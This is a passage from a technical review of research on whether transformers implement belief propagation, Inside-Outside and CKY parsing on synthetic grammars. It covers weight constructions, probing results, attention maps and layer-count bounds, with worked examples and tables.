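For the root of the full tree, this match adds little to the accuracy result, since the exact distribution puts all its weight on one symbol. It adds more for k above 0, because the leaves then don't fully determine the root, and the network is trained only on single-symbol labels, not on the probabilities it is supposed to output. Garnier-Brun and colleagues regard the match as strong evidence that transformers "spontaneously implement exact inference".

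That claims more than the result shows. The training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest at the true conditional probabilities, so any sufficiently flexible network that gets close to the minimum will match them, however it computes them. The match shows that training succeeded. The authors are more careful in their summary for general readers, where they write that the models "begin to approximate" belief propagation.

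Uniformly random sequences are a better test of whether the function extends beyond typical data, because the training loss gives little weight to most of them. They are unlikely but possible, so BP_0 has a proper answer for each. The masked-prediction network still follows the exact probabilities on these sequences, though less closely.

### With one mask, the messages are certain

Masked prediction on the full tree tests only part of the algorithm, even though the answer depends on all 15 visible leaves. With only one leaf hidden, each of its complementary subtrees is fully visible. Every pair has one possible parent, so the symbol at the top of each subtree is known, and the upward message from it is 1 for that symbol and 0 for the rest.

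Call the four known symbols s_1 to s_4, starting from the hidden leaf's sibling. Finding them takes 11 look-ups in a table of parents. Now suppose that the hidden leaf has symbol a, and write h_0 = a. The pair h_0 and s_1 fixes the leaf's parent h_1, the pair h_1 and s_2 fixes the grandparent h_2, and so on up to the root, h_4. The exact answer is

P(leaf = a | other leaves) ∝ prior(h_4) · M(h_1 → h_0, s_1) · M(h_2 → h_1, s_2) · M(h_3 → h_2, s_3) · M(h_4 → h_3, s_4),

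with the two children swapped wherever the leaf's branch is on the right. Repeating this for all four values of a takes 16 production probabilities. In belief propagation, the sums over hidden symbols now have only one non-zero term each. In the construction from the previous section, each column of the q-by-q table likewise has a single non-zero entry.

The task requires a network to look up parents and multiply known probabilities, but not to combine two uncertain messages. The network could even replace the multiplication by adding the logarithms of the probabilities and letting the final softmax exponentiate the total, which would avoid the piecewise approximation of squares. A close match on this task therefore doesn't show that a trained network can carry out the general upward rule.

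Truncated trees require some probabilistic inference that the full tree does not. With k = 2 and one hidden leaf, the messages inside each block of four are still certain, and so are the top symbols of the three blocks without the mask. But those three symbols only make some root symbols more likely than others, so the network has to multiply the evidence from the three blocks, combine it with the prior, and sum over the possible roots. In the four-leaf example with k = 1, the weight for X having symbol 1 is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6, with one term for each root symbol, whereas on the full tree each choice for the hidden leaf leaves only one possible root.

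Root classification at k above 0 also requires combining uncertain evidence, although it doesn't require a sum over hidden symbols. Truncation therefore tests the use of uncertain evidence about the root in both tasks. It does not make the upward messages uncertain at the lower levels. Hiding several leaves would do that, but Garnier-Brun and colleagues hid one at a time, reasoning that a single leaf is already 6.25% of the sequence.

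Adding random noise to every leaf has a similar effect, because the messages are then uncertain throughout the tree and exact inference needs nontrivial sums at every level. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, trained transformers to recover 16-leaf sequences from this kind of noise. With enough training data, the networks came close to belief propagation. They had eight layers, four heads per layer and vectors of 512 coordinates. Eight layers is 2ℓ for this tree, enough for separate upward and downward passes, so the result is encouraging for transformers in general but does not show that ℓ layers with one head can learn the full algorithm.

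### Could the networks have memorised the answers?

The grammar can produce all 4¹⁶ sequences, about 4.3 billion, and the larger training set contains at most one in 16,384 of them. Some sequences are much more common than others, so this fraction understates how often a test sequence will resemble a training sequence. Still, a network could not score well on random sequences by storing whole examples.

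The network could still memorise parts of sequences. Half a sequence has eight leaves, so there are only 4⁸ = 65,536 possible halves. The larger training set contains 524,288 halves, an average of eight of each. In principle, a network could memorise the top symbol for many common halves and combine the symbols for the two halves of a sequence, without computing the levels in between. The number of weights doesn't rule this out, since storing a symbol for every half takes only about 131,000 bits. Such a table would be less reliable for rare halves, and uniformly random sequences contain many of them. This might explain some of the looser match on those sequences, although ordinary approximation error could too. Excluding certain halves from the training set would better distinguish a stored table from a general rule.

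Every sequence is also possible under this grammar, so the hidden leaf could always have any of the four symbols, and the network has to learn how likely each one is. In some related models, many pairs of symbols never occur, so a network can learn something just from which pairs are absent.

A network can perform well on test data and still depend somewhat on individual training examples. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* found that when networks were trained on 12,000 sequences, the sequences they generated began to get unusually close to the training data while the test loss was still falling. With 70,000 training sequences, the effect was negligible. The masked-prediction networks were trained on 262,144 sequences with a smaller set of symbols, so a large effect seems unlikely, but the task and grammar were different.

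### Nearby correlations usually come first

As the network trains for masked prediction on the full tree, its outputs first resemble those of a heavily truncated BP_k, then those of algorithms with smaller k, and finally those of BP_0. This means the network first uses correlations within small blocks and later uses correlations across larger parts of the tree.

The root classifier shows the same order less obviously. Early in training on the full tree, its accuracy rises on test data from every truncation level. Later, accuracy on the most truncated data falls to the level of BP_0 while accuracy on the full tree keeps rising. The drop occurs because the network has begun to use long-range correlations that the truncated data do not contain.

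Garnier-Brun and colleagues attribute the order to signal strength. Correlations between nearby leaves are stronger, so they stand out sooner from random variation in the sample. This also fits their finding that learning to classify the root takes more data at intermediate truncation levels than on the full tree, because truncation weakens the correlations between distant leaves. For their root-classification attention maps, they trained networks on 2¹⁷ sequences for k = 0 but 2²⁰, about a million, for the higher levels.

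The amount of training data also limits how far up the tree a network gets. In the noisy-leaf experiments, networks trained on 5,000 sequences came closest to BP_2, and those trained on 12,000 came closest to BP_1. Networks trained on 70,000 sequences approached BP_0. The changes from one level to the next were gradual.

But transformers don't always learn trees one level at a time. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, trained two-layer decoders to predict the last of four leaves, using grammars in which a pair can have several possible parents. With dense grammars, where each parent uses many pairs, the network first learned to predict the leaf from its sibling. It began to use the other two leaves only after a plateau spanning about three orders of magnitude in training steps. The number of steps grew roughly as q for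 the first stage and as q³ for the second. With sparse grammars, where each parent uses only a few pairs, the network learned to use all three leaves together, without a plateau, in a time that grew roughly as the square root of q.

By this classification, the grammar of Garnier-Brun and colleagues seems closer to the dense kind, because it has q pairs per parent on average and the effective number of pairs in the dense phase grows as a power of q. But four symbols are too few for these scaling laws to be conclusive, and the unequal weights reduce the effective number of pairs. Still, the step-by-step learning may well reflect this kind of grammar rather than a built-in tendency to run belief propagation from the bottom up.

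### What the attention maps look like

In the construction, each layer attends to a larger and more distant block of leaves than the previous layer does. Garnier-Brun and colleagues compared this pattern with the attention weights of networks trained on masked prediction. They averaged the weights over 10,000 sequences.

For the full tree, the maps show a similar progression, in which different layers mix information over different distances and larger blocks appear in later layers. Maps for k = 1, where the tree has the same shape, look much the same. For k = 3, where each block contains only two leaves, the clearest pattern is attention to the neighbour. For k = 4, the attention is nearly uniform. This also makes sense, because all the visible leaves then affect the prediction of the hidden one only through the root, and their evidence can be added up without regard to blocks.

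Every network had the same architecture, but the attention patterns changed with the value of k in the data. This makes the evidence more convincing than a single map would be. But an average over 10,000 sequences can look like fixed, position-based attention even if the weights vary considerably with the symbols. The maps also show where information could come from, but not what the feed-forward networks do with it.

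The root classifiers had messier attention maps than the networks trained on masked prediction. Blocks of the expected size appeared, but layers did not correspond clearly to levels of the tree. This is probably because the readout uses every position, so no single vector has to collect all the evidence, and training can divide the work among positions and layers in many ways. In masked prediction, one vector has to contain everything needed for the answer. The tidier maps there may therefore be due as much to the task as to any tendency of training to favor belief propagation.

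### Reading ancestors from the vectors

A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal vectors. Garnier-Brun and colleagues froze a trained masked-prediction network and attached probes with 64 hidden units after each of its four layers. Each probe used the vector at one leaf to predict the symbols of that leaf's ancestors. Probes on later layers could predict higher ancestors, in the order expected from the construction.

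The probes also did well one level higher than expected from the construction. The authors attribute this to the probes' own ability to compute a parent from its children. That explanation requires the evidence from the sibling branch to be present already, because a probe at one position has no access to other positions. The network may therefore collect evidence somewhat earlier than it combines it.

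Two controls help rule out the possibility that the probes alone computed the ancestors. In one, the authors trained the probes only at the first and last positions and tested them at every position. Accuracy fell because the probes had not learned to separate symbols from unfamiliar position information, but the order of the layers remained visible. In the other, they probed the final vectors of networks trained on truncated data. These probes accurately recovered ancestors only up to the level where truncation began. For k = 2, for example, the probes recovered the two ancestors immediately above a leaf but not the higher ones. A probe that could solve the task from the raw symbols alone would not have this limit.

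Pretraining gives a more practical indication that the network contains information about ancestors. Networks first trained on masked prediction needed far fewer labelled sequences to learn root classification. Masked prediction never supplies the root's symbol, so the network must have learned useful information about it from the leaves.

These results don't show that the network uses the ancestor symbols to make its predictions. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), for instance, a probe recovered the nesting depth of brackets with a correlation of 0.67, but removing the directions it used did not change accuracy on the harder tests. Garnier-Brun and colleagues didn't try a comparable intervention. One could replace the vector components that encode an ancestor's symbol with those for another symbol and check whether the probabilities at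 the masked leaf change as the message rules require.

Such tests are feasible in small transformers. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 networks, each with two layers, one head per layer and 4,051 parameters. The data consisted of a cause and two effects in shuffled order, so the network sometimes had to infer the cause from the effects. When they altered the internal representation of the belief about the cause, the predictions shifted in line with Bayes's rule. The 16-leaf experiments lack this kind of evidence from interventions, although a tree with one parent and two children does not test a chain of messages through several levels.

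### Fewer layers also work

The networks have four layers, matching the tree's height of four, because this makes their internal computation easier to interpret and gives them enough layers for the paper's construction. On the full tree, root classifiers with fewer than four layers also reached optimal accuracy. The four-layer network needed the fewest training examples, the three-layer network needed almost as few, and only the one-layer network needed far more.

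A two-layer network that finds the root of a four-level tree can't be climbing one level per layer. It must combine several levels in one layer or use a different method, and a later section considers how this is possible. The four-layer network could do the same. Its orderly attention maps suggest that it spreads the work over its layers, but having four layers doesn't force it to.

The number of layers needed may also depend on the grammar. In preliminary experiments on trees of height two, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta found that one attention layer was enough to reach the exact optimum for very sparse grammars, but networks needed a second layer for grammars near the boundary between sparse and dense.

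Networks with the same architecture can learn different internal computations on the same tree. Doshi and colleagues trained eight-layer decoders on 16-leaf trees from two artificial languages that shared their upper production rules. They compared the networks' internal vectors with the two exact algorithms from the previous section, the two-pass version and the shortcut of ℓ + 1 steps. Some networks resembled the two-pass version and others the shortcut, depending on the size of the training set and how often sentences mixed the two languages. Both algorithms give the same probabilities, so comparing outputs could not have shown which one a network resembled.

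## When the tree is unknown: the Inside-Outside algorithm in a transformer

The constructions so far rely on a tree whose shape is known in advance, but the structure of an ordinary sentence depends on its words, which often allow several structures. Exact inference then requires the Inside-Outside algorithm, which is belief propagation with one more sum. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) gives transformer weights that carry out this algorithm. The construction uses about two layers per word and one attention head per grammar symbol, far more than the masked-prediction models of the time had. Zhao and colleagues also trained networks on sentences from a grammar and looked for traces of the algorithm, but those results are harder to interpret.

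### A sum over every tree

A probabilistic context-free grammar generates a sentence by rewriting symbols, starting from a root symbol. Some symbols produce an ordered pair of symbols, with probabilities M(a → b, c) as before. Others produce a single word. The tree can have any shape because a branch can end at any level, and an observer sees only the words.

A three-word sentence has two possible binary tree shapes. A 25-word sentence, the average length in the Penn Treebank, has about 1.3 trillion. (The Penn Treebank is a collection of English sentences that linguists have annotated with parse trees.) The Inside-Outside algorithm, which James Baker published in 1979, avoids listing the trees by working with spans, or runs of neighbouring words, and a 25-word sentence has only 325 spans.

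The inside probability in(i, j, a) is the probability that symbol a produces exactly words i to j. For a single word, the grammar gives it directly. For a longer span,

in(i, j, a) = Σ M(a → b, c) · in(i, k, b) · in(k+1, j, c), summed over all b and c and all split points k from i to j − 1.

The outside probability out(i, j, a) is the probability that the root produces the words before i, then the symbol a, then the words after j. For the whole sentence it is 1 for the root symbol and 0 for the others. For a shorter span it has two parts, one for a as a left child and one for a as a right child:

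out(i, j, a) = Σ M(b → a, c) · in(j+1, k, c) · out(i, k, b), summed over b, c and k > j,

plus Σ M(b → c, a) · in(k, i−1, c) · out(k, j, b), summed over b, c and k < i.

These are the upward and downward rules of belief propagation with a sum over k added, because the point where a span divides is unknown. Dividing in(i, j, a) · out(i, j, a) by the probability of the sentence gives the probability that the true tree has symbol a over exactly the span from i to j.

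### Three words and two trees

The phrase "plastic cup holder" can mean a holder for plastic cups or a cup holder made of plastic. Suppose the root produces a compound followed by a noun with probability 0.6, or an adjective followed by a compound with probability 0.4. A compound is an adjective followed by a noun, or two nouns, with probability 0.5 each. An adjective is "plastic" or "red", with probability 0.5 each. A noun is "plastic" with probability 0.2, and "cup" or "holder" with probability 0.4 each.

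| Step | Quantity | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inside, compound over "plastic cup" | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.14 |
| 1 | Inside, compound over "cup holder" | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08 |
| 2 | Inside, root over the phrase | 0.6 × 0.14 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.0496 |
| 3 | Outside, root over the phrase | 1 |
| 4 | Outside, compound over "plastic cup" | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| 4 | Outside, compound over "cup holder" | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
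| 5 | Outside, adjective at word 1 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.08 |
| 5 | Outside, noun at word 1 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.048 |

The tree that groups "plastic cup" has probability 0.14 × 0.24 / 0.0496, or 68%, and the other has 32%.

The last two rows don't depend on word 1, so they can also be used to predict it when it is masked. The odds that the masked word is an adjective rather than a noun are 0.08 to 0.048, which makes "plastic" 38.75% likely, "red" 31.25%, and "cup" and "holder" 15% each. Exact inference has to use both trees, because choosing the likelier tree first and predicting from it alone would give "plastic" 35% and "red" 25%.

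### One layer for each span length

The constructions of Zhao and colleagues have 2n − 1 layers for sentences of up to n words. Layers 1 to n − 1 compute inside probabilities, with layer t covering all spans of t + 1 words. Layer n sets the root's outside probability to 1 and moves stored inside probabilities to neighbouring positions, where the outside rule needs them. The remaining layers compute outside probabilities, from spans of n − 1 words down to single words. With three words, the five layers match the five steps in the table.

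In the fixed-tree construction of Garnier-Brun and colleagues, attention moves messages and the feed-forward network multiplies them. Here the attention scores do the multiplication. Each position i stores the inside probabilities of the spans that start or end there. Because a score is a dot product, it can be any weighted sum of products of a number stored at i and a number stored at j. If the weights are the entries of M, the score between words i and i + t is exactly in(i, i+t, a), summed over all split points. A large negative term makes the score for every other pair of positions negative, and a ReLU, which replaces the softmax, sets those scores to exactly zero. The value vector only needs to contain a constant for the head to write its score into the right coordinate.

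Each head delivers one number per position, so every grammar symbol needs its own heads. The first version uses four per symbol because it stores each span at both ends and the outside rule has two parts. For q grammar symbols, this gives 4q heads per layer and a width of (4q + 1)n.

The second version uses relative positions and needs only q heads and a width of 2qn + 1. Each position stores the inside probabilities of spans that end there and the outside probabilities of spans that start there. To compute a longer span, a position attends to every possible split point. Each score is the contribution of one split, and adding the scores gives the sum over k. The head must select a different block of stored numbers for each distance, so it subtracts 1 from every coordinate of the key and adds 1 back only in the block that fits the distance. Probabilities never exceed 1, so a ReLU sets all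 the other blocks to zero. The two parts of the outside rule involve positions on opposite sides of the span, so a single head can handle both.

Both theorems are exact in the strictest of the three senses from the first section, with the corresponding weakness that nothing rescales the inside probabilities. If each word contributes a factor of about 1/100, a 25-word sentence has probability 10⁻⁵⁰, too small for an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number. The constructions also use ReLU attention, which is not standard, because a softmax would force the scores to sum to one and lose the quantities they are supposed to carry.

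The constructions use many heads because they do the arithmetic in the attention scores. In the first version, computing each span at position i requires information from only one other word at a time. One ordinary softmax head could copy that word's whole vector to position i, a second could do the same in the other direction, and the feed-forward network could form the products from squares, as in the fixed-tree construction. With 1,600 symbols, that could take tens of millions of products per layer, although a grammar with few permitted rules would need far fewer. The theorems therefore show one way to divide the work between the heads and the feed-forward network, but they don't show that the number of heads must grow with the grammar.

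### From 1,600 heads to 15

The grammar that Zhao and colleagues learned from the Penn Treebank has about 1,600 symbols, so the second version needs 49 layers, 1,600 heads per layer and 80,000 coordinates for a 25-word sentence. Longer sentences need more. BERT, the masked-prediction model they used for comparison, has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 768 coordinates.

To shrink the construction, they first computed probabilities for only the most frequent symbols, keeping 10, 20 or 40 of the symbols that produce pairs, and outside probabilities for 45 of those that produce words. Next, they replaced the 20 numbers for each span with 10 or 15 weighted sums, chosen separately for each span length to preserve as much of the correlation between symbols as possible. One head can compute a weighted sum as easily as a single entry because all heads in a layer use the same keys.

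In the next table, perplexity measures uncertainty about a masked word, so a perplexity of 50.80 is equivalent to choosing among about 51 equally likely words. F1 measures, from 0 to 100, how well the spans in the predicted trees match those linguists marked.

| Symbols kept that produce pairs | Numbers computed per span | Perplexity | Sentence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 50.80 | 78.77 |
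| 40 | 40 | 54.09 | 75.43 |
| 20 | 20 | 55.16 | 71.91 |
| 20 | 15 | 55.52 | 71.33 |
| 20 | 10 | 57.05 | 65.31 |
| 10 | 10 | 59.57 | 60.32 |

The version with 15 heads raises perplexity by 9.3% and lowers F1 by 7.4 points. The paper's theorem gives the perplexity increase as 8.6%, but that is the figure for 20 heads. Its F1 score with 15 heads is still far better than that of always branching to the right, which scores below 40. All these numbers come from running the approximate algorithm itself, not a transformer with the corresponding weights.

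The reduced construction has 1,275 coordinates for 25 words, not much more than BERT, but it has 51 layers, two more than before, because the 45 word-producing symbols now share 15 heads over three layers. Zhao and colleagues had no way to reduce the depth to BERT's 12 layers and pointed out that GPT-3 has 96. But the required depth grows with sentence length, so even 96 layers are enough only up to about 48 words.

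### The best prediction does not determine the method

Zhao and colleagues also proved that Inside-Outside achieves the lowest possible loss in masked prediction when the sentences come from a probabilistic context-free grammar. For one masked word at position i, the proof is the calculation from the example:

P(word i = w | other words) = Σ P(a → w) · out(i, i, a) / Σ out(i, i, b),

where the upper sum runs over all symbols a and the lower over all symbols b that produce words. If the training procedure masks a fixed share of the words at random, one can treat the mask as an extra word that every such symbol produces with that probability. The altered grammar is again context-free, and the same formula applies.

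The paper suggests that training on this loss may lead a network to learn the algorithm implicitly. The theorem alone doesn't support this because, as with the fixed trees, a network's method can't be inferred from its low loss. Nor does the theorem imply that an optimal network must contain information about the tree. For example, two grammars might form every three-word sentence from three independent nouns, with one always grouping the first two words and the other always grouping the last two. Both generate the same sentences with the same probabilities, so the best predictor is the same for both and can't be used to determine which tree is correct.

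Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, made a similar objection, calling the existence of a transformer that runs such an algorithm "not entirely satisfactory" because it leaves open whether training finds that transformer. They also noted that the same algorithm has exponentially many implementations, which differ in the order of the steps and in which spans they skip. A trained network could run one of them and look nothing like the construction.

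### What the trained networks contained

Zhao and colleagues generated ten million sentences from the Penn Treebank grammar and trained RoBERTa models, a variant of BERT, to fill in masked words. With models trained on real text, a common worry is that a probe relies on what the words mean. A probe cannot do that here, because the generated sentences have no meaning beyond the grammar.

One set of probes was used to recover the parse tree. These probes took the vectors of each word and the end marker as input and predicted whether the next pair of words joins higher or lower in the tree than the previous pair. Another set took the vectors of a span's first and last words and predicted the probability, as computed by Inside-Outside, that the tree contains that span. The results below are for probes with 16 hidden units.

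| Layers | Heads | Perplexity | Tree F1 | Correlation, 2-word spans | Correlation, 10-word spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24 | 104.5 | 73.3 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 12 | 12 | 106.7 | 73.7 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 12 | 104.6 | 73.6 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 12 | 105.8 | 72.6 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 12 | 110.6 | 64.8 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 12 | 3 | 117.4 | 62.6 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

The exact algorithm scores 81.6 on the same trees. Probes on the input vectors, before any layer, score below 41, so the networks build up information about the parse.

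In the table, three layers do about as well as twelve, and a single layer raises perplexity by only 4%, although the construction needs 49 layers for an average sentence. Even in the deeper networks, the tree score hardly improves after layer 3 or 4. As with the shallow networks on fixed trees, a three-layer network can't be following the layer-by-layer construction, but it could be computing the same thing in fewer layers. It could also be far from exact. The perplexities don't show which, because the exact algorithm's 50.80 is for sentences with one masked word, while training presumably masked several words at once, which makes prediction harder.

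The tree scores also depend heavily on local information. About half of the spans in a balanced tree contain two words, and F1 counts every span equally. Zhao and colleagues gave a probe only the input vectors of three neighbouring words and still got an F1 of 62.7, close to the one-layer network's score. Predicting the probabilities of long spans is therefore a better test.

But a good result on long spans could come from the probe itself, so they used control tasks, in which a probe has to learn random labels from the same vectors. For span probabilities, they assigned a random number to every pair of words. If a probe predicts the random numbers nearly as well as the real probabilities, its success is weak evidence about the network.

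| Span length | Linear probe, real | Linear probe, random | 16-unit probe, real | 16-unit probe, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

For short spans, the probes do clearly better on the real probabilities than on random numbers. At ten words, the linear probe does worse on the real probabilities, and the 16-unit probe does only slightly better. Rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the spans, fall from 0.71 at two words to 0.43 at ten for the 12-layer, 12-head network. Most long spans have probabilities close to zero, and the probe can't put them in order. The evidence for Inside-Outside quantities therefore comes mainly from short spans, where local cues might be enough, and is weak for the long spans that would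 need the algorithm.

The attention patterns fit the construction only loosely. Heads in later layers attend over longer distances on average, but each layer mixes many distances, while the first construction assigns one span length to each layer. Zhao and colleagues wrote that the model "may also use some mechanism far from the Inside-Outside algorithm".

The choice of grammar probably made the task too easy. Allen-Zhu and Li found that transformers with about 100,000 parameters learn a grammar derived from the Penn Treebank to good accuracy, because neighbouring words usually reveal their parent. They designed harder grammars with strings of up to 729 symbols. On the hardest, a linear probe identified the symbol just below the root with 94% accuracy in a decoder trained to predict the next symbol, 78% in a masked-prediction model and 69% in an untrained network. Their explanation for the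 masked model's lower accuracy is that a masked symbol can usually be guessed from the 20 or so symbols around it, so the model seldom needs to work out the top of the tree.

### Parsing when many trees are plausible

A more direct test is to train a network to parse and then make the grammar more ambiguous. Khalighinejad, Liu and Wiseman (2023) did this in *Approximating CKY with Transformers*, using the CKY algorithm, which finds the most probable tree by following the inside recursion with a maximum in place of the sum. They trained encoders on about 200,000 sentences with their CKY parses, from random grammars with 20 symbols that can expand into pairs of symbols, and added data until performance stopped improving.

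| Rules in the grammar | Uncertainty about the tree | F1, standard transformer | F1, best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| 400 | 3.99 | 87.9 | 91.1 |
| 800 | 9.74 | 74.8 | 81.8 |

The second column is the average entropy of the tree given the sentence. If the logarithms are natural, an entropy of 9.74 corresponds to about 17,000 equally likely trees. CKY scores 100 in every row. The best variant uses the same weights in every layer and gets the parse from gradients of a learned score, which resembles one way of deriving CKY.

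With the 800-rule grammar, the trees predicted by the standard transformer were less probable than the CKY trees by a factor of about 1.6 per rule, which compounds over the 35 rules in a tree for 18 words. So although there were many plausible trees, the network wasn't losing F1 by choosing one almost as probable as the best. Some of the gap may come from a few forbidden rules, which the scoring penalises heavily. Either way, the network had not learned to compare whole trees reliably.

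The same method did very well on real treebanks. On English it scored 95.6, against 95.5 for a strong parser that runs CKY on top of a transformer, and it was about twice as fast. So a transformer can parse English very accurately without anything like CKY, and a high parsing score on English is poor evidence that a network has learned the algorithm. Khalighinejad and colleagues limit their negative result to the architectures and losses they tried.

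### Later work on unknown trees

*Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that the number of layers need not grow in proportion to sentence length, at least for the simpler problem of deciding whether a grammar can produce a given string. For a string of n words, its transformer repeats a block of layers about log n times. It splits the tree at a node that leaves parts of at most half the size, then splits those parts the same way, rather than building spans up one word at a time. Considering all possible cuts at once takes on the order of n⁶ padding symbols, or roughly 240 million for 25 words. If no string has more than one parse, n³ padding symbols and log² n repetitions are enough.

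This doesn't directly give a faster Inside-Outside, because the same tree can be cut in many ways and a sum of probabilities would count it several times. The repeats are harmless when checking only whether some tree exists. Another way to save layers is to limit the height of the trees, as in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026).

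Experiments now use grammars whose ambiguity researchers can control. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) introduces a family of grammars in which every leaf is at the same depth, but each parent has two or three children, so the tree's shape varies. Two words can look like a pair when they belong to a group of three. The wider context usually resolves this if the grammar has few rules, but with many rules whole sentences become ambiguous.

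In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trained decoders on such a grammar, with height 3 and 1,872 possible tree shapes, to predict the last word of a sentence from the others. When the tree was fixed, a three-layer network was enough, and after each layer a probe could read off the best prediction for one more level of the grammar. When the tree varied, in networks with six and twelve layers, a symbol just below the root became readable around the middle layer, and the second half of the network gradually improved the prediction. This resembles an inside pass followed by an outside pass.

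Parley could not get three-layer networks to reach the optimum on varying trees, even with greater width and about ten million training steps, and conjectured that four layers are the minimum. Six layers, or 2ℓ, trained better and more stably, and twelve brought no further gain. Zhao and colleagues' construction would use 53 layers for the longest sentences, which have 27 words. The useful depth in these experiments seems to depend on the tree's height rather than the sentence's length.

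However, this grammar has few enough rules that a sentence usually has only one complete tree. The network has to reject false groupings but rarely has to weigh several full parses against each other, which is where the networks of Khalighinejad and colleagues had trouble. The evidence for the two passes also comes only from probes, not from interventions. Singh (2026) did intervene, on a simpler kind of language, in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*. Removing the direction that a probe had used to read the depth of a stack made prediction accuracy collapse almost completely.

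## Grammars of fixed depth: layers that grow with the height of the parse tree

A parse tree's height can be much smaller than the number of words in its sentence. With three children per parent, six generations produce 729 words, and the Inside-Outside construction would need 1,457 layers for a sentence that long. In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (June 2026), Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues prove that a decoder with 43 layers is enough for a related task, predicting the next word.

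With this reduction, the number of attention heads grows with the number of possible tree shapes, which can be astronomical. The network also computes only which words may come next, not how likely each one is. Allen-Zhu and Li had already trained ordinary decoders with 12 heads per layer that come close to the correct probabilities on trees of this height, although it is less clear how these decoders do so.

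### One head for each tree shape

The theorem covers grammars in which every word is exactly ℓ steps below the root and all the rules for a given symbol have the same number of children. Two trees have the same shape if they look the same once the symbols are erased. For a grammar whose trees take c shapes, the network has ℓ transformer blocks with c heads each, followed by 5ℓ + 7 feed-forward layers without attention. (In the proof, the answer is ready after 5ℓ + 2 of these.)

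If the shape is known, a word's position determines its place in the tree. Each head therefore assumes one shape. At the last word of a phrase, the head collects the symbols of the phrase's children from the positions where those children end. It outputs a single number, which has to encode the sequence of children. For example, if the symbols are numbered 1 to 9 and the attention weights are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the children 3, 7 and 2 give 3.72, which no other sequence gives.

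The feed-forward network then looks up this number in a stored list of rules and outputs the parent's symbol. The next block does the same one level up. Each shape has its own ℓ coordinates, so the total width is cℓ. If a shape doesn't fit the sentence, some group of children will usually have no parent, and the network outputs a null symbol.

After ℓ blocks, the vector at the latest word encodes which phrases are complete at each level. The remaining layers work down from the root, five per level, and look up what can come next. In the paper's worked example, seven words reduce to one complete large phrase, one complete small phrase and a left-over word. Only one rule for the root starts with that large phrase, so the next large phrase is known. After the complete small phrase, it must continue with a particular small phrase, and the permitted next words are the two that can follow the left-over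 word inside that phrase.

The proof has a gap, because it assumes that a group of children has only one possible parent. Suppose "x y" can be an A or a B, but only a B can follow "u". A network that always records A cannot finish parsing "u x y". It could store the set of possible parents instead, but covering all the cases might then take more hidden units than the paper's bound allows.

### Why the number of shapes explodes

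Suppose the root has three children and every other parent can have two or three. The number of shapes then grows as follows.

| Height ℓ | Longest sentence | Shapes, and so heads per block | Layers, this construction | Layers, Inside-Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 19 | 17 |
| 3 | 27 | 1,728 | 25 | 53 |
| 4 | 81 | 6.6 billion | 31 | 161 |
| 6 | 729 | 2 × 10⁸⁸ | 43 | 1,457 |

Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their result gives no tight bound for a real corpus such as the Penn Treebank. The result is more useful for a grammar with few tree shapes but many sentences. With a single shape, one head per block is enough, as in the fixed-tree construction of Garnier-Brun and colleagues.

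The paper describes the construction as dynamic programming, which means solving each subproblem once, storing the answer and reusing it, but the construction omits most of the reuse. Thousands of trees can contain the same three-word phrase, and Inside-Outside parses that phrase once for all of them. The construction gives each tree shape its own head and coordinates, so the network parses the phrase again for each shape.

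The attention is also unusual in that its weights come from a fixed table with one entry per pair of positions, with no softmax. The paper sketches a standard version that uses position vectors and large attention scores. This substitution looks less troublesome here than it would be for Inside-Outside, where the scores carry the probabilities. Here the scores only select positions, so a little attention on the wrong positions does no harm as long as the resulting error is well below the gaps between the stored numbers.

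### Permitted words are not probabilities

In the theorem, error is the total probability that the network gives to words that cannot come next. It doesn't depend on how the network divides the remaining probability among the permitted words.

A simple example grammar has two sentences, "hello Ann" with probability 0.9 and "hello Bob" with probability 0.1. After "hello", the grammar permits both names. The construction gives both names the same score α and "hello" a score of 0, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The next table uses α = 10.

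| Prediction after "hello" | Ann | Bob | hello | Error as the theorem defines it | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probabilities | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.325 |
| The construction | 0.49999 | 0.49999 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.693 |
| Always "Bob" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite |

A larger α brings the construction's error as close to zero as desired, but the two names stay at one half each. The theorem's definition would accept even the last row, although it is wrong nine times out of ten. (Strictly, the definition also needs an end-of-sentence symbol, because no word can follow a complete sentence.)

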